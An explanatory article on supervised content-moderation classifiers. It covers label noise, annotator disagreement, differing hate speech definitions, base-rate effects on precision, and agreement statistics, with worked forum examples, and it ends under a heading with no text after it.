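# Label noise, differing definitions and retraining costs in supervised content classifiers

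## How a supervised content classifier is built and where its limits come from

A supervised content classifier is a model that learns from examples people have already judged to identify posts, comments or chatbot messages that break a rule. The judgement attached to each example, such as "violating" or "not violating", is its label, and the people who assign labels are annotators. A forum that bans harassment might pay annotators to label 50,000 old comments, train a model on them and then run every new comment through it. Few forums could afford to have people read everything their users post, but a classifier can score all of it and pass on the small part that looks bad. How well this works depends on the quality of the labels, the wording of the rule the annotators followed, and whether the forum's comments and rules still resemble those at the time of training.

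Platforms have long used keyword filters and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files. The best-known supervised classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017 and that returns a toxicity score for a short text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and report a peak of 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. The Oversight Board, which rules on appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, reports in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that Meta and other companies are moving moderation to large language models. However,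 *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that specialised classifiers remain strong baselines for detecting toxic and offensive language.

### From a written rule to a deployed model

The rule that users see is often a sentence or two. Annotators need a longer document, the labelling guideline, which covers cases such as a quoted slur or a threat made as a joke. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its own moderation classifier, with much of the account devoted to this guideline. The team divided undesired content into five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and graded some of them by severity. A call for violence against a group has a different code from a derogatory stereotype, and a hateful remark quoted in order to comment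 on it does not count as undesired. The team held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on cases where outside annotators and in-house auditors disagreed, then clarified the instructions.

The next step is choosing which examples to label, which is hard because violations are rare. Among the user prompts that the OpenAI team sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm. At that rate, finding 1,000 such prompts by random sampling would mean reading 2.5 million. The team instead used active learning, in which the current model helps pick what people label next. They scored a large random batch of traffic with the latest model, then selected some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In their experiment, about 40% of the items chosen this way received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random.

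Annotators make mistakes and differ in judgement, so several of them often label each item, and the builder merges their labels, usually by majority vote. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *HateDay* for 240,000 tweets, randomly sampled from a single day in September 2022 and covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Each language or country had three annotators, who practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect agreement. All three then labelled the same 20,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, two agreed on 6.4%, and all three differed on 0.2%.

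Annotators agreed unanimously on 93.4% of tweets, but an average of only 0.7% of tweets were hateful, so the tweets on which annotators split outnumbered the hateful ones by about nine to one. Majority voting hides this disagreement because a tweet gets the same label whether the vote was two to one or three to nil. Tonneau and colleagues found that the hateful tweets the best models missed were more often ones on which the annotators had split.

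The next step is fitting the model, and builders today usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of general text. They adjust its internal parameters on the labelled examples until its output, a score between 0 and 1, is high for violating examples and low for the rest. OpenAI's classifier was a small GPT model with eight separate output layers, one for each category it had to detect. A classifier built this way learns only from text and labels, so the written rule influences it through the labels alone. A policy-reading classifier, by contrast, is a language model that receives the written rule together with the content and judges the content by that rule.

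The builder sets a score threshold, such as 0.7, and the system flags every comment that scores above it. The platform that deploys the classifier decides what happens to flagged comments, and may remove them or send them to a human reviewer.

### Counting the mistakes

Take a forum that receives 1,000,000 comments a day, of which 1% break the rules. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all content that is violating. Suppose the forum's classifier catches 80% of the violating comments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. All of these figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A day then looks like this:

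| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Not violating | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 17,900 | 982,100 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of violating comments that the classifier flags, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are violating, here 8,000 of 17,900, or about 45%. The classifier wrongly flags only one innocent comment in a hundred, but there are so many innocent comments that these 9,900 errors outnumber the 8,000 violations it catches. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the forum would have to cut its wrong flags from 9,900 a day to about 890, or roughly one innocent comment in 1,100.

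F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For the forum it is 0.57. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not useful here because the forum's classifier is 98.8% accurate, while a program that never flags anything would be 99% accurate. Google warns developers about this problem in its teaching material. The OpenAI team met the same problem when they checked their annotators. Because nearly everything was harmless, annotators and auditors could agree almost all the time and still disagree about the cases that mattered. The team therefore audited, for each category, ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and computed F1 on those.

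Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and recall does not. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of innocent comments wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *r* at 80% and *f* at 1%, precision is 98.8% on a test set that is half violating. It falls to 45% at the forum's 1% prevalence, and to 36% at the 0.7% that Tonneau and colleagues measured for hate speech. Their figure ranged from 0.2% of tweets in Kenya to 1.7% in India, so 1% is a realistic round number, though high for some kinds of violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. At 0.15%, about one in nine of the forum classifier's flags would be correct.

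The base rate also changes what a score means. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set that was half toxic and half not. Suppose that on such a set a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70% chance of a violation. On the forum, where 1 comment in 100 is a violation, a comment with the same score would have about a 2.3% chance of being one. Researchers have often applied ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 to Perspective's scores, frequently without reporting them.

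Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The outer rows below are again assumptions:

| Threshold | Violations caught | Innocent comments flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6,000 | 2,970 | 67% | 60% | 0.63 |
| As in the example | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Lower | 9,000 | 29,700 | 23% | 90% | 0.37 |

The higher threshold has the better F1 score but lets through 4,000 violations a day. A forum might accept that if the violations are spam, but probably not if they are threats of violence.

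Any single threshold gives only a partial picture, so researchers often report ROC AUC, which covers all of them. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of innocent items flagged at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page from the same developer material, describes ROC AUC as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models but misleading for judging a deployed one. Straight lines through the forum's single known point (1% of innocent comments flagged, 80% of violations caught) already enclose an area of 0.895, and a real curve would normally lie above them. So a classifier with a ROC AUC of about 0.9 or better can still be wrong on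 most of its flags.

Google recommends ROC AUC for comparing models on roughly balanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots are easy to misread on strongly imbalanced data, and they prefer to plot precision against recall. The area under the precision-recall curve, which many papers call average precision, falls as violations become rarer. A random scorer gets an ROC AUC of 0.5 at any base rate, but its average precision is about equal to the base rate, which is 0.01 on the forum.

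The forum's classifier, which catches 80% of violations by flagging 1.8% of all comments, also outperforms the public models that Tonneau and colleagues tested. They found that even with the best public model for each language or country, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For the forum, that would be 100,000 comments a day. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most places. Platforms may do better with their private models and extra signals, such as user reports and account histories.

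### Where the limits enter

Each dataset's labelling guideline defines the rule in its own way, and a model trained on that dataset reproduces the definition whether or not it suits the platform using the model. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective. On hateful content labelled under OpenAI's own categories, OpenAI's classifier had the higher average precision, 0.80 against 0.69. On Jigsaw's toxic-comment data, Perspective was ahead, 0.98 against 0.93, though OpenAI had no category that exactly matched "toxic". Each classifier did better on the data that shared its definition, so neither result settles which is better.

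Annotators introduce label noise when they slip, giving a label that differs from the one they would usually give if they applied the stated definition attentively. Disagreement, by contrast, is a stable difference of judgement between annotators that more care would not remove. When violations are rare, even a little noise can make a large share of the "violating" labels wrong. Suppose the forum labels 10,000 random comments, 100 of them violating, and annotators slip on 1% of both violating and innocent comments. They will mark 99 of the 100 violations correctly but also mark 99 innocent comments as violating, so half of the "violating" labels will be wrong.

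Label noise also affects estimates of the base rate, because platforms calculate them from labelled samples. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. It attributed the change to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples.

A classifier stays the same after deployment unless it is updated, but the content it labels and the definitions it should apply can change. In content shift, the material changes while the definition stays the same, as when users invent a new slur or a new spelling of an old one. In definition shift, the same material should now receive a different label, usually because the platform has rewritten its rule. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates definition shift with a dataset of 50,000 posts about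 hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The same posts were labelled at four levels of risk under an old policy and again under a new one, and 10,000 of them changed label.

Some of the mismatch between training data and real traffic exists from the start if the builder trains on data from other sources. Markov and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones, then tested it on OpenAI's own traffic. Its average precision for self-harm was 0.086. After they added 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic, it rose to 0.621.

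A classifier trained directly from raw content to policy labels stores its knowledge of what a post contains and what the policy forbids in the same parameters, so nobody can edit one without affecting the other. According to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a paper on separating the two, every new policy or shift in the distribution of labels means retraining the full pipeline. If the forum amends one clause of its harassment rule, it has to revise the guideline, brief the annotators, relabel, refit, choose a new threshold, test and redeploy. If the amendment changed as many labels as the one that Lu and colleagues studied, 10,000 of the forum's 50,000 training examples would have the wrong label under the new rule until they were relabeled, and nothing in the data would mark which ones.

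## Writing the definition the labels will follow

Before the forum pays anyone to label 50,000 comments, it has to write down what counts as a violation. In *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared nine English and German datasets with similar aims and found no standard definition across them, as well as contradictory labels within them.

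### Five definitions applied to three comments

*DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) reprints the first three definitions below, which come from datasets of tweets. Older papers cite Talat and Hovy's dataset as Waseem and Hovy. The fourth is Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, as given in *Harmful Language Datasets* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2023). The last is one category from Qwen3Guard, a family of models that screen chatbot conversations (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen Team, 2025).

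| Source and term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy (2016), offensive | Meets any of 11 criteria, such as "uses a sexist or racial slur", "negatively stereotypes a minority" or "criticizes a minority (without a well founded argument)" |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017), hate speech | Expresses "hatred towards a targeted group", or is meant "to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult the members of the group" |
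| Founta and colleagues (2018), hate speech | Much the same, but aimed at an individual or group "on the basis of attributes such as race, religion, ethnic origin" |
| Jigsaw, toxicity | A "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely "to make you leave a discussion" |
| Qwen3Guard (2025), unethical acts | "Any immoral or unethical content or acts", including bias, stereotypes, offensive language and insults |

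Take three invented comments from the forum. One user writes "Whoever planned this meeting is an idiot." Another writes "Cyclists are smug idiots, all of them." A third writes "Immigrants here should learn the language before they complain about the buses." A literal reading of each definition gives these labels:

| | Meeting | Cyclists | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy | No: no minority involved | No: cyclists are not a racial or other such minority | Yes: criticises a minority without a well-founded argument |
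| Davidson | No: targets one person, not a group | Yes: insults the members of a group | No: neither hatred nor a clear insult |
| Founta | No: not about an attribute like race | No: cycling is not an attribute like race | No: neither hatred nor a clear insult |
| Jigsaw | Yes, if it would make you leave | Yes, if it would make you leave | Unclear: depends on what is "unreasonable" |
| Qwen3Guard | Yes: an insult | Yes: an insult | Unclear: depends on what counts as bias |

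Only Jigsaw's and Qwen3Guard's rows are the same, and their labels come from different clauses. The phrase about attributes changes the label on the cyclist comment between Davidson's and Founta's definitions, which look almost interchangeable. The politest of the three comments is the only one that violates Talat and Hovy's definition.

Real datasets contain similar pairs. Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) found a comment labelled as hate for suggesting that Mexicans have enough open space in their own countries and don't need "ours". In another dataset, a German sentence meaning "We don't want any Russians here!" was labelled "not hate".

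Definitions also differ on who can be a target. Khurana and colleagues point out that the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset excludes attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals, while the Measuring Hate Speech corpus includes attacks on dominant groups. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), some chatbot safety benchmarks label only the user's prompt, while others label the prompt and answer together. Its audit relabelled samples from several benchmarks under a single policy and treated the changed labels as policy differences or borderline cases, which need not be errors in the original labels.

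### From a contested concept to a guideline

Social scientists have a procedure for defining what they measure, and Hartmann and colleagues use it to judge Perspective. It starts with a concept, a broad notion such as harassment whose meaning people dispute. The builder turns the concept into a construct, which states explicitly what to measure, and then into an instrument, which specifies how to measure it. A classifier's instrument includes the labelling guideline, the material that annotators see and the model itself.

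Suppose the forum starts from the concept of harassment. To turn this into a construct, it has to decide whether one insult is enough or only a repeated pattern counts, whether the target must be a forum member, and whether banter between friends is exempt. The guideline then has to state these decisions as tests that annotators can apply, with worked examples. If only repeated insults count but annotators see one comment at a time, they can't apply the rule, however well the guideline explains it.

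*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) provides something close to a checklist for defining hate speech. It breaks 20 definitions, from research papers, platform policies, official documents and chatbots, into 14 elements. Almost every definition covers the form of communication, the target, and what makes the content a problem. The paper adds a fourth basic element, the attribute that motivates the attack, because without it hate speech is hard to tell from merely offensive language. Only some definitions cover other elements, such as implicit hate, exceptions and possible consequences. If the forum's definition leaves one of these open, each annotator has to decide it alone.

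A team that borrows a definition from an official body still has to make these choices. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) compares several such definitions. The Council of Europe's 1997 wording covers expression that would "spread, incite, promote or justify hatred based on intolerance". The United Nations' 2019 working definition also covers "pejorative language" about people because of their identity, so it could include a demeaning remark that incites nobody. The UN notes that there is no universally agreed legal definition of hate speech.

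Perspective's annotation guideline did not match Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. The public definition required a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme joined these two conditions with "or", so either was enough. The comment about the meeting is probably not toxic under the public definition, because few people would leave a forum over it, but it is toxic under the annotation scheme.

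The size of the gap depends on how often the two conditions occur together. Suppose that 3% of the forum's comments are rude, 2% are likely to drive people away, and 1% are both. Then 10,000 comments a day are toxic under the "and" definition and 40,000 under the "or" definition. A classifier that reproduced the "or" labels perfectly would have a precision of only 25% for a user who relied on the "and" definition. Testing the classifier against more labels from the same annotation scheme would not reveal the problem, because the classifier would match them all.

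The condition about leaving was also a poor choice in itself, because readers react differently to the same comment. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Annotators who apply such a condition have to predict how readers they know nothing about will behave. The forum can avoid this by choosing conditions that annotators can check against the comment and its thread, such as whether the comment insults another member by name.

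### Prescribing one reading or asking for annotators' own

An annotator may find the cyclist comment hateful even though the forum's guideline protects only groups such as races and religions. The forum has to tell annotators whether to apply the guideline's single definition or report their own beliefs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

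Descriptive annotation works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. In another study across eight countries, opinions about sexually explicit language varied strongly, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Such labels can show a platform how different users would receive its decisions, but they are expensive because a representative picture of opinion on one comment takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One team collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority view from carelessness when the instructions don't specify a correct answer.

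Prescriptive annotation suits moderation, where a platform wants the same rule to apply to everyone. If two annotators disagree, either one has misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate, and the platform can act on either problem. If the platform publishes the guideline, outsiders can also read it and object to it. However, a long guideline takes work to write and learn, and the Facebook moderator guidelines that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. The platform must also choose one view over others, which Röttger and colleagues warn can shut out marginalised groups if nobody consults them.

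They argue that most datasets fall between prescriptive and descriptive labelling, because the annotators received too little instruction to apply one rule consistently and were too few to represent a range of opinion. Prescriptive labels are the obvious choice for training the forum's classifier, but the forum could first run a small descriptive survey to learn where its members would draw the line.

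A prescriptive guideline is more useful if annotators record which part of it they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) says that they normally don't, and proposes that they report the relevant guideline along with the class for every item. The forum could then amend its clause on insults and pull out the comments that annotators had labelled as violating under that clause. This works best when the amendment narrows the rule. A wider rule will also cover some comments that annotators had passed as harmless, and the forum will have to search for those.

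### Does a clearer definition end disagreement?

If annotators disagree because the rule is vague, a clearer definition should reduce the disagreement. Korre and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Harmful Language Datasets*. They assembled five batches of 200 posts, balanced between harmful and harmless, from existing datasets of hate speech, offensive language, aggression and toxicity. Crowdworkers labelled the posts under five definitions. Four were published definitions of toxic, abusive, offensive and hateful language, and the fifth covered any of these. Only the term and its definition changed, while the instructions and examples stayed the same.

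Agreement was low overall and varied between datasets and between repetitions. The two broadest definitions, toxicity and the catch-all, gave the most consistent results, but even their agreement stayed below 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha. Annotators labeled posts from Davidson's hate speech data more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech, the category for which Davidson's team had collected them.

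The same study shows that labels can change a lot even when the definition stays the same. A model trained on Davidson's original hate speech labels was 82% accurate on held-out posts with their original labels. After crowdworkers relabelled those posts under Davidson's own definition, the model was 64% accurate against the new labels. Some of that drop may be due to careless work, although the researchers used test questions to screen the crowdworkers. Still, the two-sentence definition was not enough to reproduce the original judgements.

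Expertise and formal legal wording did not eliminate disagreement either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in law or criminology whether each of 100 hateful tweets was prosecutable under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The task took about ten hours for all three laws, including three hours of reading. The kappa values below are averages over pairs of experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

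| Law | Average kappa | All three: prosecutable | Experts split | All three: not prosecutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 33 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 | 33 | 59 |

Much of the experts' difficulty lay in judging from a short tweet whether it could incite violence. They also disagreed about how much background to consider. Two saw no racial motive in a tweet that called for deportations and used the hashtag #BuildThatWall. The third took into account the political climate and the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. A one-sentence guideline on whether to use such background knowledge could have prevented that disagreement.

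Breaking a legal test into smaller questions helps annotators agree only to a limited extent. The same paper describes an earlier project in which Zufall and colleagues turned EU hate speech law into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Annotators agreed moderately on which group a post targeted and what conduct it involved (kappas of 0.52 to 0.70), but less on whether the post was punishable (0.33 to 0.43).

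The best reply to all this comes from Röttger and colleagues, who ran an experiment on how much instruction annotators need. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
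| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, and annotators disagreed about much the same posts with or without it. Detailed guidelines made a very large difference. This helps to explain the other results, because the crowdworkers in *Harmful Language Datasets* had one or two sentences of definition with examples that didn't change to match it, and the legal experts had statutes with no guidance on applying them to tweets. The claim that a clearer definition cures disagreement therefore has good support if "clearer" means full instructions for difficult cases, but is wrong if it means a better-worded sentence.

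The experiment covered only 200 tweets and one set of guidelines, and it did not separate the effect of worked examples from that of additional rules. High agreement shows only that annotators applied the guidelines the same way. They could have agreed just as well on the wrong labels if the guidelines had used Perspective's "or" instead of "and".

Even good guidelines can't remove every source of disagreement among annotators. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, attribute disagreement to operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, and recommend a different response to each. When annotators misunderstand or misapply the task, they need training and quality control. When a rule against "offensive language" doesn't address quoting it for educational purposes, the rule needs clarification. When annotators hold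 different values, the platform has to decide how to account for them.

They add that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means taking a side. If the forum states that general criticism of immigrants is allowed, its annotators will label the comment about the buses consistently, but those who thought it hostile will still think so, as may many of the forum's users.

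### Does the model learn the definition?

A model can fail to follow the guideline even when its annotators followed it faithfully. Khurana and colleagues tested this for six widely used hate speech datasets, including the three in the tables above. They listed what each definition covered, such as its target groups, whether dominant groups counted, and whether it included slurs, stereotypes or incitement to violence. They then trained two language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each dataset. They ran the models on HateCheck, a set of simple test sentences, after adjusting its labels to fit each definition. Because the sentences were simple, the researchers expected accuracy of at least 80% on anything that a definition explicitly covered.

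Most of the models fell short of their datasets' definitions, although they had done reasonably well on test data from the same datasets. Davidson's definition covers hatred, insults to groups and incitement to violence, but models trained on that dataset did well only on violence. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus explicitly includes dominant groups, but its models often missed attacks on them. This may be because of the training data, in which annotators labelled 120 of the 528 comments mentioning men as hate and gave opposite labels to similar sentences calling men trash. Talat and Hovy's dataset is about racism and sexism, yet the word "black" appeared in only 64 training tweets, 11 of which were labelled "racist".

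Models trained on the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset did best. Its annotators worked from extensive guidelines over many rounds, which is consistent with the case for prescriptive annotation. But the dataset had other advantages too. It is large, more than half of its examples are hateful, and some of its creators also built HateCheck. When Khurana and colleagues cut the hateful share to 10%, the models did clearly worse on other datasets. Even models trained on the full version flagged hostility towards white people, which the definition excludes. Of the training examples that mentioned "white", 746 were labelled "hate", many of them statements of white superiority, and 394 were not. The models had probably learned to associate the word with hate.

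HateCheck's short, artificial sentences differ from real posts, so part of the gap may come from that difference. Removing the separate "offensive" class from three of the datasets also raised accuracy on most aspects. But the forum would still have too few examples of some violations. Among 50,000 randomly chosen comments it would find about 500 violations. If one clause accounts for 2% of them, the training data will contain about ten examples of that violation, however carefully the forum has worded the clause. The forum should therefore count its examples for each clause before training and collect more where there are few.

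### Labelling the cases on which policies differ

A platform that supplies a classifier to many customers can't write one definition that suits them all. To deal with this, the Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the customer's policy. The customer can run the classifier in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe.

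Models assigned most of these labels. The team had found that changing the proportion of safe and unsafe training examples made a model more or less permissive. They split their training data into halves, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and used both models to label the other half. When the two models disagreed, the team labeled the example controversial. The label therefore marks content near a model's boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the content human policy writers would argue about.

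The benefit shows up on tests of user prompts. These are F1 scores for the version with 4 billion parameters:

| Test set | Two labels only | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |

Aegis has a strict policy and the other two are more permissive, so no single threshold does well on all three. The team suggests that some datasets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others are meant to stop them before they reach the chatbot. On tests of chatbot answers, the difference between the modes was mostly small.

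The gains depend on picking the right mode for each test set, and the Qwen Team's reported averages use the better mode each time. A customer without labelled examples of its own would have to guess which mode to use. The extra label also offers only two boundaries, one stricter overall and one more lenient, so it can't make the classifier allow insults to cyclists while banning insults to colleagues.

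Human annotators can mark contested cases more directly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses ASSEBench, where each record has one human label under a strict protocol and another under a lenient one, and treats a record as ambiguous when the two differ. The forum could label a few hundred borderline comments the same way before it settles its rule. The people writing the guideline would then decide each comment whose labels differ, and could include it as a worked example.

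## Measuring noise and disagreement in the labels

Once the forum has a guideline, it can pay annotators to label its 50,000 comments. Some labels will be mistakes, and others will differ because the annotators hold different views. The forum has to measure how often each happens, because more careful labelling fixes only the mistakes.

### Slips, systematic errors and disagreement

Slips, such as missing an insult in the last line of a long comment, are roughly random, so labelling the comment again often exposes them.

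An annotator who makes a systematic error will repeat it when relabelling, so relabelling will not reveal it. For example, an annotator who wrongly believes that the forum's rule on attacks against groups protects cyclists will mark every insult to cyclists as violating both times. If a poor training session gave the whole team that belief, the annotators will also agree with each other.

The guideline determines whether a lasting difference between annotators counts as a systematic error or a disagreement. Annotators may reasonably disagree on how to label the comment about immigrants and the buses if the guideline doesn't cover it, but once the guideline specifies a label, anyone who keeps giving the other one is making a systematic error.

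Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, distinguish disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that persists. They also point out that people's beliefs change, so an annotator who labels a comment differently a year later may not have made a mistake either time.

Label counts can reveal that an annotator applies a different standard, but not why. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator's agreement with the other two was close to chance. The new annotator may have misread the instructions or seen stigma that the others overlooked.

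Asking the annotators about their labels is more informative. *Hatemoji* (2021), which introduces a set of test sentences for hate expressed with emoji, had three annotators label 3,930 sentences. It reviewed the 289 that they disagreed on or that one of them called unrealistic, and interviewed each annotator to tell mistakes from faulty sentences. It judged 119 of these to be ambiguous or unrealistic and replaced them.

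For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators answered detailed questions about what comments in Reddit threads implied, such as whom each comment was about. On a set of 47 English comments, they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differing answers, corrected mistakes and classified the remaining differences. Once mistakes and compatible answers no longer counted as disagreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement came from different but valid readings.

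That result probably makes disagreement look more benign than it is. The annotators were judging their own work. They had also already agreed about the toxicity of all 47 comments, so the exercise doesn't explain why people disagree about whether to flag a comment at all.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when violations are rare, as the OpenAI team found when they checked their annotators. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

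kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 comments:

| | B: violating | B: not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: not violating | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Two annotators agree on 85 of 100 comments. One labels 20 comments "violating" and the other labels 25. If they had kept those totals but assigned labels at random, they would on average both have said "violating" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of comments and both "not violating" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so chance agreement is 65%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

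Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators and computes chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also handles missing labels and ordered scales, such as a toxicity rating from 1 to 5. All three come to 0.57 on this small table, but they can differ on messier data.

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be low when violations are rare, even if annotators agree on nearly every post. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of them hateful. If one annotator finds it and the other labels every post as not hateful, they agree on 99% of posts but have a kappa of 0.

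Suppose that each of the forum's annotators misses 20% of violations and wrongly marks 1% of clean comments, and that their errors are independent. On randomly chosen comments, two of them will agree 97.7% of the time and have a kappa of 0.35. On a set where half the comments are violations, the same two will agree 83% of the time and have a kappa of 0.65. Kappas from datasets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

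Other statistics define chance agreement differently. For the same labels from the forum's two annotators, Cohen's kappa is 0.35, Randolph's kappa is 0.95 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.98. The Hatemoji paper reports a Randolph's kappa of 0.85, which isn't directly comparable with a Fleiss' kappa from another study.

With those cautions, published agreement values for toxicity and hate speech are mostly low. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, measured agreement on Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments that Jigsaw released for training toxicity classifiers. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's written policy. *HateCheck* (2020) reports agreement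 on the simple test sentences that Khurana and colleagues later used to check models against the definitions used in their datasets. The table also includes the toxicity judgements in Schouten and colleagues' data.

| Material and judgement | Annotators | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity, 2017 labels | Crowdworkers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.14 |
| Civil Comments, toxicity, 2022 labels | Three pools, two of them from minority groups | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 to 0.27 |
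| 50 Civil Comments, toxicity, 2023 labels | Two pools experienced in subjective labelling | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.27 and 0.40 |
| Reddit comments in six languages, toxicity | Three per language | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Tweets in eight languages: hateful, offensive or neutral | Three trained annotators per language | Fleiss' kappa | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Constructed sentences, hateful or not | Five per sentence, from a trained group of ten | Fleiss' kappa | 0.93 |

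On a common scale from Landis and Koch, values of 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Agreement was almost perfect only on the sentences that researchers wrote to be clear-cut. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the pool with at least five years of subjective labelling experience agreed less than the pool with one year, though the pools had only six and four members.

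The Twitter audit also shows how much a category's rarity matters when measuring agreement. The same annotators labeled part of the sample for both scams and adult content, and they agreed on more than 97% of tweets for each. Raw agreement makes the two sets of labels look equally good, but the average kappa across languages was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams, which Tonneau and colleagues describe as both rare and hard to label consistently.

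### What a few errors do to a rare label

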